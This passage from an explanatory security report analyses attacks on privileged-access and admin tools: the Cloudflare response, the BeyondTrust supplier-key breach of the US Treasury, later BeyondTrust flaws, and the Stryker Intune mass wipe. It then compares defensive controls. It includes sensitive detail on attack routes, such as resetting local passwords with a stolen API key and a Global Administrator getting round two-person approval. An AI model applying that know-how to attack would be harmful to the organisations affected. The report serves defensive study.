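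An automatic alert exposed the intrusion at 16:00 on 23 November, two minutes after the intruder added the Smartsheet account to an administrators' group. Cloudflare disabled that account 35 minutes later, found the false employee account 48 minutes after that, and removed Sliver the next day. The response was quick, but it began nine days after the first probe because the intruder had until then used accounts that already had the necessary rights.

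Prince and colleagues credit access controls, firewall rules and hardware keys with keeping the intruder out of Cloudflare's global network and customer data. The security firm CrowdStrike found nothing that Cloudflare had missed. Cloudflare still changed more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and sent the São Paulo equipment back to its manufacturers. They found no sign of tampering, but Cloudflare replaced the hardware anyway. It believed a government was behind the attack and thought the intruder might use what he had read about the network to return.

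Rotating four more credentials in October would have taken far less work. Cloudflare believed nobody used them, which was a reason to delete them rather than leave them alone. Deleting them would have broken nothing unless some connection still relied on them, in which case its users would have complained and Cloudflare would have learned who they were. A list with an owner for each service account would have shown the same thing without the interruption.

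Cloudflare acted more broadly after the Salesloft Drift attack in 2025. It disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, issued new secrets before reconnecting the services, and began replacing those secrets every week. It also replaced the credentials for its accounts with all other outside internet services, even where it had no evidence that the hackers had obtained them.

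## BeyondTrust and the US Treasury, December 2024: the security supplier's own key

In December 2024 the US Treasury learned that hackers had been accessing its employees' computers through its technical support software. The hackers had stolen a key from the software's supplier, BeyondTrust. Nothing public suggests that anyone at the Treasury left a password exposed or approved a login prompt, whereas at Uber an intruder had apparently opened the vault with a valid password left in a script.

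A year earlier, BeyondTrust's staff had caught Okta's intruders using a stolen session, so the company had some practice at spotting a misused credential.

### What a remote-support product does

Remote Support, the BeyondTrust product the Treasury used, lets a technician control an employee's computer over the internet. According to BeyondTrust's *Remote Support Security in Cloud Whitepaper* (2024), the technician can also transfer files and read diagnostic information. The product works on laptops, servers, cash registers, phones and network equipment. With an extra component, it can reach computers that nobody is using.

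Remote Support also contains a vault that can scan a network for administrator accounts, store their passwords and enter a password into a remote login without showing it to the technician. A single system can therefore both control employees' computers remotely and store the passwords to the company's servers.

Some customers self-host the product on their own equipment, and others rent an instance, a separate copy that BeyondTrust runs in the cloud. BeyondTrust keeps each customer's data in that customer's instance, so one customer cannot read another's. But to patch and repair the instances, BeyondTrust needs credentials that work across all of them, and the separation between customers does not stop someone who holds those credentials.

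Technicians can log in to an instance through their employer's identity provider or with a local account, which exists only inside the instance. A customer may require a hardware key at the identity provider, but local logins bypass the identity provider. Anyone who can reset local passwords may therefore be able to log in without the hardware key, much as the 2020 Twitter hackers used the company's support tools to get around users' own passwords.

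### From another company's software to the Treasury's screens

BeyondTrust finished its investigation in early 2025. The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) quotes its account of how the hackers moved from one system to the next:

1. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's application, which BeyondTrust did not name.
2. The flaw let them into an "online asset" in one of BeyondTrust's AWS accounts.
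3. From that asset they obtained an infrastructure API key, a secret that programs present when they send commands to BeyondTrust's systems.
4. The key worked on a separate AWS account, which ran the infrastructure for Remote Support.
5. They used it to reset the passwords of local accounts on customers' instances.

The breach affected 17 customers, all using the cloud version. The hackers could presumably log in with the new passwords and connect to computers as a technician would. The U.S. Treasury Department (2024) described the result less precisely in its 30 December letter to Congress, writing that the hackers used the key to override the service's security and reach employees' workstations.

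Companies divide their cloud systems into separate accounts so that an intruder in one has no rights in the others. BeyondTrust had done this, but the key, which an intruder could get from an asset in the first account, gave access to the second. Like the file share at Uber, that asset did not need to be powerful itself.

The key's scope probably mattered more than where BeyondTrust kept it. In 2022, Okta's support engineers could trigger a password reset but could not choose the new password. The resets at BeyondTrust gave the hackers access, so the key evidently had no such limit. A supplier seldom needs to reset a customer's password, and asking the customer to approve each reset would have taken little time.

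### Two flaws with an unclear role

During the investigation, BeyondTrust also found two flaws in its own products. Its account of the attack does not include either flaw as a step, though news reports often present them as the hackers' way into the Treasury.

The more serious flaw, listed as CVE-2024-12356 in a public catalogue of security flaws, let someone with no login run commands on the server behind Remote Support or a related product, Privileged Remote Access. The other, CVE-2024-12686, let someone who already had administrative privileges upload malicious files and run commands on the underlying operating system, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Vulnerabilities in BeyondTrust Products*.

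CISA put both flaws on its list of those that attackers are known to have used. The news site Cybersecurity Dive reported that the hackers in this case had exploited them, but that BeyondTrust had not specifically explained the flaws' role. The security company Rapid7 has since written that Chinese hackers used the two flaws to breach the Treasury, although Rapid7 also notes in its technical analysis that the Treasury's disclosure does not mention the critical one.

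The hackers may have used the flaws in at least two ways, though both are guesses. If they had reset an administrator's password, they would have had the privileges that CVE-2024-12686 requires, and could have used that flaw to get from the application to the server it ran on. Or they could have used the critical flaw on some instances without the key.

Rapid7 also found that every working attack it could build on the critical flaw depended on a second, previously unknown flaw in the database program PostgreSQL. Software that passes a visitor's text to a database has to mark it as text so that the database does not run it as a command. A PostgreSQL tool mishandled certain invalid characters and could run text as a command even when the software had marked it correctly. Rapid7 found a way to attack Remote Support using the PostgreSQL flaw without the critical one. BeyondTrust's patch blocked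 both attacks but did not fix the flaw in PostgreSQL.

Nothing public establishes that PostgreSQL was the application BeyondTrust left unnamed, and BeyondTrust says the first flaw was at an asset in a different AWS account from the one that ran Remote Support. A customer reviewing its exposure should treat that flaw and the flaws in Remote Support as separate problems, because patching Remote Support would not have protected anyone from a stolen supplier key.

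### Six days in December

The dates come from the Treasury's letter and from BeyondTrust's statements to CyberScoop and on its blog, which Cybersecurity Dive summarised.

| Date, 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 December | BeyondTrust notices unusual activity on one customer's instance |
| 5 December | It finds that the problem affects several customers, revokes the key and suspends their instances |
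| 8 December | It publishes an advisory and tells the Treasury |
| 16 December | It discloses the critical product flaw and has patched all its cloud instances |
| 30 December | The Treasury informs Congress |

BeyondTrust was much faster than Okta, which in 2023 took almost three weeks after the first customer's report to issue a general warning. Stopping the attack before writing to customers is reasonable, and suspending the instances should have closed this route on 5 December. But the hackers had also obtained employees' usernames and passwords, according to a Treasury report that Bloomberg reviewed. The Treasury had no reason to change them until it heard from BeyondTrust on 8 December.

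The larger doubt is about what happened before 2 December. In a March 2025 report on American charges against Chinese hackers, The Record dates the Treasury hack from about September to December 2024. That period may include time the hackers spent preparing or inside BeyondTrust's own systems. But if they were already accessing Treasury computers in September, neither BeyondTrust nor the Treasury noticed for about three months.

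BeyondTrust's cloud service keeps session records that nobody can edit, but only for up to 90 days. Customers who want them for longer must copy them elsewhere. By 8 December, records from before about 9 September could have expired. The Treasury told Congress that it had "access to detailed logs" but did not say how far back they went.

### What the hackers reached

The Treasury's letter confirms that the hackers reached "certain" workstations in the Departmental Offices, the department's headquarters organisation, and some unclassified documents on them. It does not give the number of workstations or documents.

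The totals come from press reports. Fortune's *Computers of senior US Treasury leaders accessed in hack* (2025), a Bloomberg story of 2 January, cites a US official's count of roughly 100 compromised computers so far. Two weeks later, Bleiberg and Tarabay's *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen's Computer in Treasury Breach* (2025) reported more than 400 computers and more than 3,000 files. The later figure is better because it comes from the Treasury report rather than an official's running count. The Treasury declined to comment on the later story.

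One of the computers belonged to Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, and the hackers opened fewer than 50 files on it. They also accessed the computers of her deputy and an acting under secretary, and material about national-security reviews of foreign investments. Fortune, citing the Washington Post, reported that they had breached the office that administers economic sanctions.

The hackers did not get into the department's email or classified systems, according to Bleiberg and Tarabay. The support software may not have been able to reach the classified systems. It is less clear why the hackers did not get into email, because a person who controls an unlocked computer can usually read whatever its user has open. To avoid detection, they worked outside office hours, when many screens would have been locked. They concentrated on documents, and Fortune's sources say they took what they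 found on the hard drives.

Those hours also weaken one of the product's safeguards. Customers can set Remote Support to ask the person at the computer to approve what a technician does, but at night nobody is there to refuse. An intruder with an administrator account might be able to turn the setting off anyway.

CISA said in January that it had no indication that other federal agencies were affected. Fortune's sources said the other victims included law firms and non-governmental organisations.

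### Attribution and denial

The Treasury attributed the hack to a Chinese state-sponsored group "based on available indicators", which it did not list. Its investigators identified the group as the one security companies call Silk Typhoon. On 17 January 2025 the department imposed sanctions on Yin Kecheng, a hacker in Shanghai whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security (U.S. Treasury Department, *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon*, 2025).

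Stronger evidence came in March, when American officials said that the rented servers used in the intrusion belonged to an account that Yin and his alleged associates had set up. Payment and hosting records could support or refute this claim, but no court has tested it.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the accusation "unwarranted and groundless" the day after the Treasury's letter. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Indictment on 12 Chinese Nationals* (2025), the ministry also rejected the charges and accused the United States of hacking Chinese technology companies. Neither reply addressed the servers. Who was responsible has little bearing on how the supplier's key worked, since it would have worked for anyone who stole it.

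### Whether these products reduce risk or concentrate it

Companies that buy privileged-access products to keep passwords out of scripts rely on one supplier's code to protect those passwords and, often, remote control of their computers. Rapid7 reports that BeyondTrust has more than 20,000 customers across all its products, including three quarters of the 100 largest American companies. The 17 victims are a small fraction of that total, but not all those customers rent Remote Support, and it is unclear whether the key could have reached many more.

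The same products came under attack again in 2026. Hacktron, a security company whose AI agents search business software for flaws, found a new one, CVE-2026-1731, in Remote Support and older versions of Privileged Remote Access. Like the critical flaw of 2024, it let anyone who could reach the server run commands without logging in. Jaiswal and Pedhapati explain in *Pre-auth RCE in BeyondTrust* that Hacktron found it through variant analysis, a search for flaws similar to known ones.

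The new flaw was in a script that BeyondTrust had already changed in its 2024 patch. According to The Hacker News (2026), Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw a recurring failure to check input from visitors. Unit 42 warned that an attacker who exploited the flaw would effectively control the product's configuration, managed sessions and network traffic.

BeyondTrust patched its cloud customers' systems within two days of Hacktron's report. In its public notice of 6 February, BeyondTrust (2026) told these customers they had nothing more to do. Self-hosted customers without automatic updates had to install the patch themselves. Someone published a working attack on 10 February, and hackers were using it within 24 hours, according to SecurityWeek's *BeyondTrust Vulnerability Exploited in Ransomware Attacks*. CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix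 the flaw and later recorded that criminals had used it in ransomware campaigns.

BeyondTrust first saw attempts to exploit the flaw on 31 January, six days before it told the public, so even a customer who installed every patch on the day it appeared could have been too late.

Hacktron counted about 11,000 Remote Support systems exposed to the internet, of which about 8,500 were self-hosted. RH-ISAC, a security group for retailers and hotels, reported in its alert *VShell and SparkRAT Observed in Exploitation of BeyondTrust Critical Vulnerability (CVE-2026-1731)* that Unit 42 had counted more than 16,400 exposed and vulnerable systems. Hacktron and Unit 42 used different scanning services, which may explain the gap. Neither count shows how many systems hackers entered.

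Where the hackers got in, they obtained administrator access, installed backdoors and copied configuration files and entire databases. Remote Support encrypts its vault's passwords in the database, so a copy alone should not reveal them. But the decryption key is in a credential store configured on the same system, and an intruder with enough control there might get both the database and the key. The Hacker News's report on Unit 42's findings does not mention decrypted vault passwords.

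Five months later, on 6 July 2026, BeyondTrust disclosed two critical login flaws in the same two products. An attacker could exploit both without logging in. Cal OES's *Multiple Vulnerabilities Impacting BeyondTrust's Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access*, an advisory from California's emergency-services office, says one of them let an attacker with network access bypass the access controls and get into the system. A long password or hardware key does not help if an attacker can make the software skip the check.

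Joseph Lee of Greenbone notes in *BeyondTrust BT26-03* that the flaws affect only certain configurations, which BeyondTrust did not disclose. Customers could not easily tell whether they were safe, so the sensible course was to patch regardless. BeyondTrust said it had found the flaws itself, using publicly available AI models, and fixed them before anyone exploited them. Attackers can search with public models too, so they may find a flaw soon after the supplier does.

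### The defenders' reply

Defenders of these products argue that working without them is riskier. Without a vault, the same passwords sit in files that nobody tracks, and without a central support tool, technicians use whatever remote-control program they can find. A central system gives the company one thing to patch and one place to look for misuse. BeyondTrust's paper makes a version of this argument, stressing recorded sessions and passwords that technicians never see. The company has a commercial interest in the argument, but the argument does not depend on that interest.

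The evidence on scattered passwords mostly supports it. GitGuardian retested old exposed credentials and found that most still worked, which suggests that companies rarely clean up secrets they are not managing. When a vault has a flaw, customers get a patch and usually a date by which they should install it, but nothing similar prompts them to replace a password in a forgotten script.

The claim about patching holds better for cloud customers than for those who host the software themselves. In February 2026 BeyondTrust protected all its cloud customers before the flaw became public, and it reported successful attacks only on self-hosted systems that faced the internet and had not received the patch by 9 February. In December 2024, however, the breach affected cloud customers, because BeyondTrust held a key to their instances. Moving to the supplier's cloud brings faster patches but exposes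 the customer to failures in the supplier's own security. Self-hosting avoids that risk but leaves patching to the customer, so it suits only those who can patch within days, or hours.

Central monitoring has a mixed record. BeyondTrust noticed something wrong on a single instance in both December 2024 and January 2026, and in 2024 this led it to discover a wider attack within days. Nobody could do this for passwords scattered over thousands of laptops. But if the September date is right, the hackers had been active for a long time before BeyondTrust noticed. A central tool also makes an intruder's connection look like ordinary support, because the tool is meant for connecting to other people's computers.

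These cases can't show whether companies with such products suffer breaches more or less often than similar companies without them. They do suggest that the answer depends on whether one measures the risk to a single company or to all customers together. A single company may well be safer with a vault and a managed support tool than with passwords in spreadsheets. But one flaw or one supplier's key can now expose many organisations in the same week, including those that made no mistake. Scattered passwords cause more individual thefts, but a thief has to find each company's passwords separately.

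Customers can reduce this shared exposure while keeping much of the benefit. Health-ISAC's *BeyondTrust Patches Critical Authentication Bypass Flaws* (2026), a bulletin for hospitals and other healthcare organisations, advises them to put remote-support systems behind a VPN or firewall and to isolate medical devices and patient databases from those systems. A VPN or firewall would have kept out the hackers who scanned the internet for exposed servers in 2026. It would not have stopped someone using the supplier's key on the supplier's own cloud, but isolation would have limited which computers that person could reach. Requiring a VPN also has a practical drawback, because employees whose VPN has failed need remote support and may be unable to reach it.

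## Stryker, March 2026: a device-management console erases the company's computers

On 11 March 2026, hackers took over an administrator's account at Stryker, an American maker of surgical robots, hospital beds and other medical equipment, and used the company's own device-management service to erase its staff's computers and phones. This took about three hours, and Stryker needed about four weeks to become fully operational again. The hackers who reached the US Treasury through its support software used a similar kind of tool, but they read documents and tried not to be noticed.

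Stryker has confirmed which tool the hackers used, but most of what is known about how they got control of it comes from one anonymous source.

### What Intune does and why it can erase a laptop

Microsoft Intune is a cloud service for managing devices. Once a company enrolls a laptop or phone, the device accepts instructions from Intune over the internet, and an administrator can send the same instruction to thousands of devices at once.

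One of the instructions is to wipe the device. If an employee leaves a laptop in a taxi, the company wants to erase it before a stranger reads its data. Omnissa's *Wipe Protection* (2026), part of the manual for a rival product called Workspace ONE, distinguishes a full wipe, which returns the device to its factory state, from an "enterprise wipe", which removes only the company's apps and settings. Neither can be undone. Intune's name for an enterprise wipe is "retire".

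A wipe command has to work without the consent of whoever is holding the device, because that person may be a thief. It therefore also works on an employee's laptop without the employee's consent.

### Three hours on 11 March

The fullest account of the attack is a BleepingComputer report, reproduced in Fixed Intel's *Stryker attack wiped tens of thousands of devices, no malware needed*. BleepingComputer's source said the attacker compromised an administrator account and then created a new Global Administrator account. Global Administrator is the most powerful role in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, and carries broad rights in Intune. Between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC, the attacker used Intune's wipe command to erase nearly 80,000 devices.

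It was between one and four in the morning at Stryker's headquarters in Michigan. Employees in the United States, Ireland, Costa Rica and Australia reported wiped devices, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and the attackers also defaced the company's Entra login page. Some employees had enrolled their own phones or computers for work, and they lost personal data too.

Five days later, Stryker (2026) confirmed in a letter to customers that the wipe had gone through Intune and disabled laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers. Stryker also wrote that its teams reacted quickly to "regain access", which suggests that its own administrators had temporarily lost control.

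Published reports do not fully explain the second step. SecurityWeek describes the first account as an Intune administrator's, but that role does not normally include the power to appoint a Global Administrator. The account may have had wider rights than the role normally gives, or the attacker may have taken another step that nobody has described. The security company Push Security writes that the attacker logged in with a Global Administrator's credentials. In that case, the new account was probably a spare, like the one Cloudflare's intruder created.

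How the attacker obtained the first login is also unclear. SecurityWeek reported that Alon Gal of the security firm Hudson Rock found passwords for Stryker administrator accounts in the logs of password-stealing malware, along with dozens of other logins for the company's Microsoft and device-management services. The logs do not show that this attacker used the passwords, or how he got past MFA if Stryker required it. Notebookcheck notes that the theory that he used stolen passwords is not a confirmed forensic finding and that Stryker had not verified it.

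Whatever the route, the new Global Administrator account gave Stryker a good chance to catch the attack. A well-run company has only a few of these accounts and rarely adds one, so it can investigate every addition. Public reports do not show how much time Stryker had to investigate before the first wipe.

### Why malware scanners had nothing to catch

A malware scanner looks for harmful programs by comparing files with known examples or watching for suspicious behaviour. The wipes at Stryker did not need a harmful program. The genuine Intune service sent each command, the device was set up to accept it, and the device's own operating system did the erasing. A scanner that blocked the command would also have blocked legitimate wipes, such as that of a stolen laptop.

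No single laptop could have detected the attack either, because wiping one device is routine. The evidence was in the console, where one new account issued tens of thousands of wipe commands in the middle of the night.

Stryker at first said that there had been no malware. It corrected this on 23 March in its *Customer Updates* (2026). Investigators from Unit 42, which also studied the BeyondTrust attacks, had found that the intruder used a malicious file to run commands and hide his activity. The file could not spread to other machines. Stryker did not say where the file ran, when the intruder installed it or whether any scanner had flagged it.

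The correction does not change how the devices were erased, but it matters for detection. The intrusion involved malware, although the wipes did not, so a scanner might have found something before the first wipe. The popular description of the attack as malware-free is therefore accurate only for the wipes. The US Justice Department called the incident a "destructive malware attack", which fits poorly with Stryker's attribution of the destruction to Intune.

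### What the attackers claimed

A group calling itself Handala took credit on the day of the attack. It said it had wiped more than 200,000 devices in 79 countries, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens, and had stolen 50 terabytes of data.

| | Handala | BleepingComputer's report | Stryker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices erased | More than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices | Nearly 80,000 | Laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers, with no number in its letter |
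| Data stolen | 50 terabytes | Investigators found no indication of theft | No evidence that the intruder entered the systems of customers, suppliers or partners |

The lower device count is more credible because it comes from a person familiar with the attack who also specified the command and the time window, while Handala wanted the damage to look as large as possible. But the lower count rests on one unnamed source, and the two counts may not cover the same machines, since Handala's includes servers that Stryker may not have managed through Intune.

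The claim about stolen data is harder to dismiss completely. Stryker's assurance concerns other organisations' systems and does not rule out that the intruder copied Stryker's own files. BleepingComputer's report that investigators had found no sign of theft is more relevant, but it appeared within a week of the attack, before Stryker disclosed that the intruder had a way of hiding his activity.

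### Handala and Iran's intelligence ministry

In Zero Day's *Iranian Hacktivists Strike Medical Device Maker Stryker in "Severe" Attack*, the journalist Kim Zetter reported that Handala presented the attack as revenge for the American bombing of a girls' school in Iran on 28 February, the first day of the war.

On the day of the attack, neither Stryker nor any cybersecurity agency had confirmed that an Iranian group was responsible, according to Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026). Check Point Research's *Handala Hack* (2026), published the next day, described Handala as a front for a hacking team affiliated with Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. On 19 March the Justice Department announced that it had seized four websites that the ministry used, including the one on which Handala claimed the Stryker attack. Investigators linked the sites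 through shared pages for leaked data, Iranian IP addresses and a common pattern of operation.

This evidence concerns who ran the websites, and those people could have claimed somebody else's attack. That is unlikely, though, because Zetter also reported that Handala's messages appeared on the hacked systems.

This attack differed from Handala's usual method. The group usually breaks in by guessing VPN passwords, according to Push Security, and Check Point Research found that it works manually inside a victim's network and runs several wiping methods at once. A company that prepared for Handala by watching for its wiping programs would not have been ready for a command from Intune.

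### Orders, operations and sales

The attack disrupted Stryker's order processing, manufacturing and shipping. Many employees could not work and went home. Hospitals had to order through sales representatives, who took the orders by hand. Stryker makes implants to fit individual patients, and shipping delays forced hospitals to reschedule some operations planned for the week of 16 March.

Stryker's products kept working. The company runs some of its hospital software on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and other products on the hospitals' own servers, all separate from the Microsoft systems that its staff used. The attacker's access therefore did not extend to the equipment in use on patients. Some hospitals or their software suppliers seem to have paused data transmissions to Stryker as a precaution, which made even the unaffected systems less useful for a while.

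Stryker filed reports with the US financial regulator on 11, 12 and 23 March. In an amended filing of 9 April, summarised by MassDevice, it said that its factories were fully operational and that it had restored its ordering and distribution systems. It judged that the attack had materially affected its first-quarter results but probably would not materially affect its full-year forecast.

First-quarter sales rose 2.6% from a year earlier to $6 billion, after growing by between 10% and nearly 12% in each quarter of 2025, MedTech Dive reported. At 10% growth, sales would have been about $430 million higher. That difference is a rough guide to the scale of the disruption, not an estimate of lost sales, because hospitals may have postponed some purchases rather than cancelled them. Stryker declined to give a total, and its chief executive, Kevin Lobo, expected the distortions to even out over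 the year. Adjusted earnings per share fell by 8.5%, according to MarketBeat. The company attributed the fall to lost production, weak sales growth, tariffs and higher interest costs.

### A limit on wipes per hour

The attacker erased 80,000 devices in three hours, or more than seven a second. No ordinary task requires that rate. Suppose the console had allowed only 100 wipes an hour unless a second administrator approved more. This limit is hypothetical, but it would leave plenty of room for lost laptops and departing employees at most companies. The attacker could then have erased only 300 devices in three hours, less than 0.4% of the actual number, and would have needed more than a month to erase all 80,000.

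Workspace ONE has such a limit. A company can set a threshold, and Omnissa gives the example of more than 10 wipes in 20 minutes. If an administrator exceeds it, the software holds further wipes, emails the people the company has chosen, and waits for someone to accept or reject the held commands. With that setting, the attack on Stryker would have stalled after about ten devices, at least at first.

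*How the "Stryker" Intune Wipe Incident Highlights a Critical Gap*, a commentary from the technology consultancy WWT, compares the threshold to a circuit breaker. It says Workspace ONE's safeguards could have prevented the attack or greatly reduced the damage, though this relies on a guess about which safeguards Stryker lacked. It also acknowledges that an administrator can turn the threshold off, after which wipes proceed at full speed, and recommends an immediate alert if anyone does.

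A limit therefore reliably protects against mistakes and against a thief with a junior administrator's account. It works against someone with the highest rights only if he cannot raise it alone. The supplier could enforce this by, for example, delaying every increase by a day. The delay would disrupt planned work little, because a company about to replace 5,000 laptops knows well in advance.

The cap would also have to cover more than wipes. Reinhard (2026) warns in *Multi Admin Approval in Intune* that an attacker who cannot wipe devices will try to retire them or send them a harmful script. An attacker who can choose which 300 devices to target could also still do real damage, for example by picking the laptops of the people who would have to respond to the attack.

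In April 2026 Microsoft began testing a new device page for Intune that separates destructive actions from the others and asks the administrator to confirm them. That should prevent some accidents, but it won't stop an attacker, who can confirm the actions too. The Intune changes Microsoft listed for April and May did not include a cap on bulk wipes.

### A second administrator's approval

Within three days of the attack, Microsoft (2026) published advice on securing Intune, without mentioning Stryker. It advised companies to limit each administrator to the devices and actions their job requires, so that someone who supports one region cannot wipe laptops in another. It also recommended phishing-resistant MFA, temporary rights for powerful roles, and a second administrator's approval for wipes, scripts and changes to administrators' roles.

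CISA (2026) repeated this advice in an alert on 18 March, to which Microsoft and Stryker contributed, and extended it to other companies' device-management products. Health-ISAC's *Best Practices* (2026), issued the day before, also recommended that administrators' everyday roles exclude bulk wipes. Much of this advice was evidently not routine practice. The security company TrustedSec describes Intune setups in which the administrator has permanent rights, uses an ordinary office laptop and can wipe a device without anyone's approval.

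Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes Intune's version of two-person approval, called Multi Admin Approval. An administrator who wants to wipe a device submits a request with a reason. Intune does nothing until an administrator from a designated group of approvers accepts the request. The first administrator must then return to the console to complete the wipe. Nobody, including a Global Administrator, can approve their own request.

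Companies could require approval for wipes before the attack. Sawyer (2025) announced the feature in August 2025 in *What's New in Microsoft Intune*, and CISA's catalogue of countermeasures already described it. But it was optional, and Sawyer presented it mainly as protection against administrators' mistakes. Whether Stryker had turned it on is not public, but if it had, the attacker found a way around it.

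Requiring approval delays urgent actions. Intune does not notify approvers of a new request, so an administrator who needs to erase a stolen laptop at midnight has to telephone one of them. If the only other approver is on a plane, the laptop stays readable to anyone who can unlock it. Microsoft advises companies to arrange cover, write down an emergency procedure, and review anything done under it afterwards. An attacker will look for that procedure too, so the account it uses needs at least as much protection as the accounts it bypasses. Requests now expire after three days instead of 30, which leaves fewer forgotten requests for someone to approve without thinking. An approval rule is also hard to maintain, as the NSA's years of trouble with two-person access showed.

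The more serious weakness involves Global Administrators, the role the Stryker attacker reportedly held. Reinhard writes that requiring approval for wipes would have stopped the attack "dead in its tracks". Later in the same article he writes that the feature gives "zero protection" against a compromised Global Administrator, who can create a second account, add it to the approvers and accept his own request. If the attacker was a Global Administrator, the two statements cannot both be true of Stryker. The second is closer to the truth, because the attacker had already created one account that night and could have created another.

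It is less clear that he could have switched the feature off. Reinhard says a Global Administrator can change the approval rules directly, but Microsoft lists changes to those rules among the actions that need a second person's approval. They also disagree about commands sent through Intune's programming interface. Microsoft says approval covers these commands, but Reinhard says it covers only those sent on behalf of a user, not those a program sends under its own credentials. A company that relies on the feature should therefore test it with both user and program accounts, and restrict its programs as tightly as its administrators.

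The approval rule would still have given some protection, so "zero protection" is too strong. The attacker would have had to know about the rule, create a second account and add it to the right group, and each step would have been logged. A new approver who accepts thousands of wipes within minutes of joining is easy to recognise. But those extra minutes would have helped only a company that was watching, and a patient attacker could have prepared the second account days earlier.

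Approval would be much harder to bypass if a Global Administrator could not appoint an approver with immediate effect. Intune could make each new approver wait 24 hours before approving any request, and notify the existing approvers of the appointment at once. Microsoft's instructions for the feature do not mention a waiting period. A 24-hour wait would have outlasted the three-hour attack on Stryker. It would also delay a company whose approvers had all lost their phones or accounts, unless the company kept one approver's hardware key in a safe.

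## Which controls would have changed the outcome

A one-day wait before new approvers could act might have saved most of Stryker's laptops, but it would not have protected Okta's customers in 2023, because those intruders took over the sessions of administrators who already had their rights. Comparing the eight attacks helps show which controls would have worked in more than one case.

| Case | How the person gained power | Tool | Who noticed | How long | What was lost |
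|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, 2012–13 | The agency gave it to him | Administrator account, download scripts | His employer, when he failed to return; then the press | About ten months | About 1.5 million documents |
| Twitter, 2020 | Phone calls and a fake login page | Support console | Staff who doubted the callers; then the public | About a day | Control of 45 accounts; about $118,000 in bitcoin |
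| Ubiquiti, 2020 | The company gave it to him | Cloud and code administrator accounts | Ubiquiti's staff | 18 days | About 155 code repositories and other data |
| Okta, 2022 | Control of a contractor's computer | Support tool (SuperUser) | Okta saw the failed login; the hackers' screenshots revealed the rest | 25 minutes | A look at two customers' accounts |
| Uber, 2022 | Repeated prompts, then (the hacker says) a password in a script | PAM vault | Uber's monitoring, by its own account; the hacker also announced himself | Not public | Staff messages and invoice data; about $2.8 million |
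| Okta, 2023 | A password, probably from a personal Google account | Support-case system, then customers' consoles | Customers, starting with 1Password | Nearly three weeks | Files from 134 customers; five hijacked sessions |
| US Treasury, 2024 | A supplier's stolen key | Remote-support software | BeyondTrust, the supplier | Days, or up to three months | More than 3,000 files |
| Stryker, 2026 | An administrator's account, by an unknown route | Device-management console | Not public; staff found their devices erased | Three hours of wiping | Nearly 80,000 devices, by one source's count |

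Three of the attacks worked through support functions. Twitter's hackers used the console for fixing accounts, Okta's first intruders used a support engineer's computer, and its later intruders read files that customers had sent to support. The Treasury's intruders also used support software, but got into it with a supplier's key. Support staff make good targets because their job is to act on other people's accounts.

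In three cases, someone had apparently left a powerful credential somewhere less protected than the systems it opened. The credential was in a script on a file share at Uber, in a personal Google account in the second Okta breach (2023), and in an asset in a separate cloud account at BeyondTrust. The two insiders, Snowden and Sharp, did not need to find an exposed credential.

The victims were also poor at detecting the breaches. The NSA, the Treasury and, in 2023, Okta learned of the main damage from somebody else, while the hackers at Twitter, Uber and, in 2022, Okta publicised their own intrusions. In a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, victims found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time (Kutscher 2026, *M-Trends 2026*) and heard from an outside party 34% of the time (SecurityWeek). Intruders with administrators' tools may be harder to spot than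 most. Mandiant partly blames slower detection on groups that imitate legitimate administrators, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. But breaches that a victim catches early also attract less attention, so they are less likely to appear in a set of well-known cases.

### Seven controls against eight attacks

In the next table, "stop" means the control would probably have prevented the main harm, "limit" means it would have reduced or delayed that harm, and "none" means it would have made no real difference to the attack. A question mark means the verdict depends on a disputed or unpublished fact.

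| Control | NSA | Twitter | Ubiquiti | Okta 2022 | Uber | Okta 2023 | Treasury | Stryker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant MFA | None | Stop | None | None | Stop | None | None | Stop? |
| Just-in-time access | Limit | Limit | Limit | Limit | Limit? | Limit | None | Limit |
| Two-person approval | Limit | Limit | Limit | None | Limit? | Limit | Stop? | Limit |
| Removal of stored secrets | None | None | Limit | None | Limit? | Stop | Stop? | Limit? |
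| Session binding | None | None | None | None | None | Limit | None | None? |
| Logs beyond the administrator's reach | None | None | Limit | None | None | None | None | None |
| Limits on bulk actions | Limit | Limit | Limit | None | Limit? | Limit | Limit | Limit |

No single control would have helped in all eight cases. Just-in-time access, two-person approval and bulk limits would each have helped in seven, but mostly by reducing the damage. Hardware keys and the removal of stored secrets could together have stopped up to five attacks, all by outsiders. No control in the table would have stopped Snowden or Sharp outright. The only pairs that would have helped in every case combine just-in-time access with two-person approval, bulk limits or the removal of stored secrets.

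### Phishing-resistant MFA

A hardware key would not have signed a login on the fake Twitter page, and at Uber it would have left no prompt for the contractor to approve. At Stryker, a key would probably have stopped the attacker if they logged in with a stolen password, but nobody has confirmed that they did.

Phishing-resistant MFA would not have changed the other five attacks. Snowden and Sharp used accounts their employers had given them. The hackers at Sitel controlled a computer that was already logged in. Okta's 2023 intruders entered through a service account and then took over sessions that had already passed the login check, including one at BeyondTrust that had begun with phishing-resistant MFA. The Treasury's intruders used a key meant for programs.

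The best measurements cover ordinary MFA. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) examined business accounts on Microsoft's login service from April to September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of suspicious sessions by hand, and the researchers used the results to estimate how many accounts attackers had taken over. The estimated risk was 0.0079% with MFA and 1.0071% without it, a reduction of 99.2%.

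Meyer and colleagues also looked at 7,861 accounts with MFA where attackers already had the password and tried to use it. MFA failed about 1.4% of the time, with a rate of 1.66% for codes sent by text message and just under 1% for Microsoft's authentication app. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells the service, and most of the attackers they counted were probably less determined than the ones who breached Twitter. They cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts in which login challenges stopped 96% of bulk phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks.

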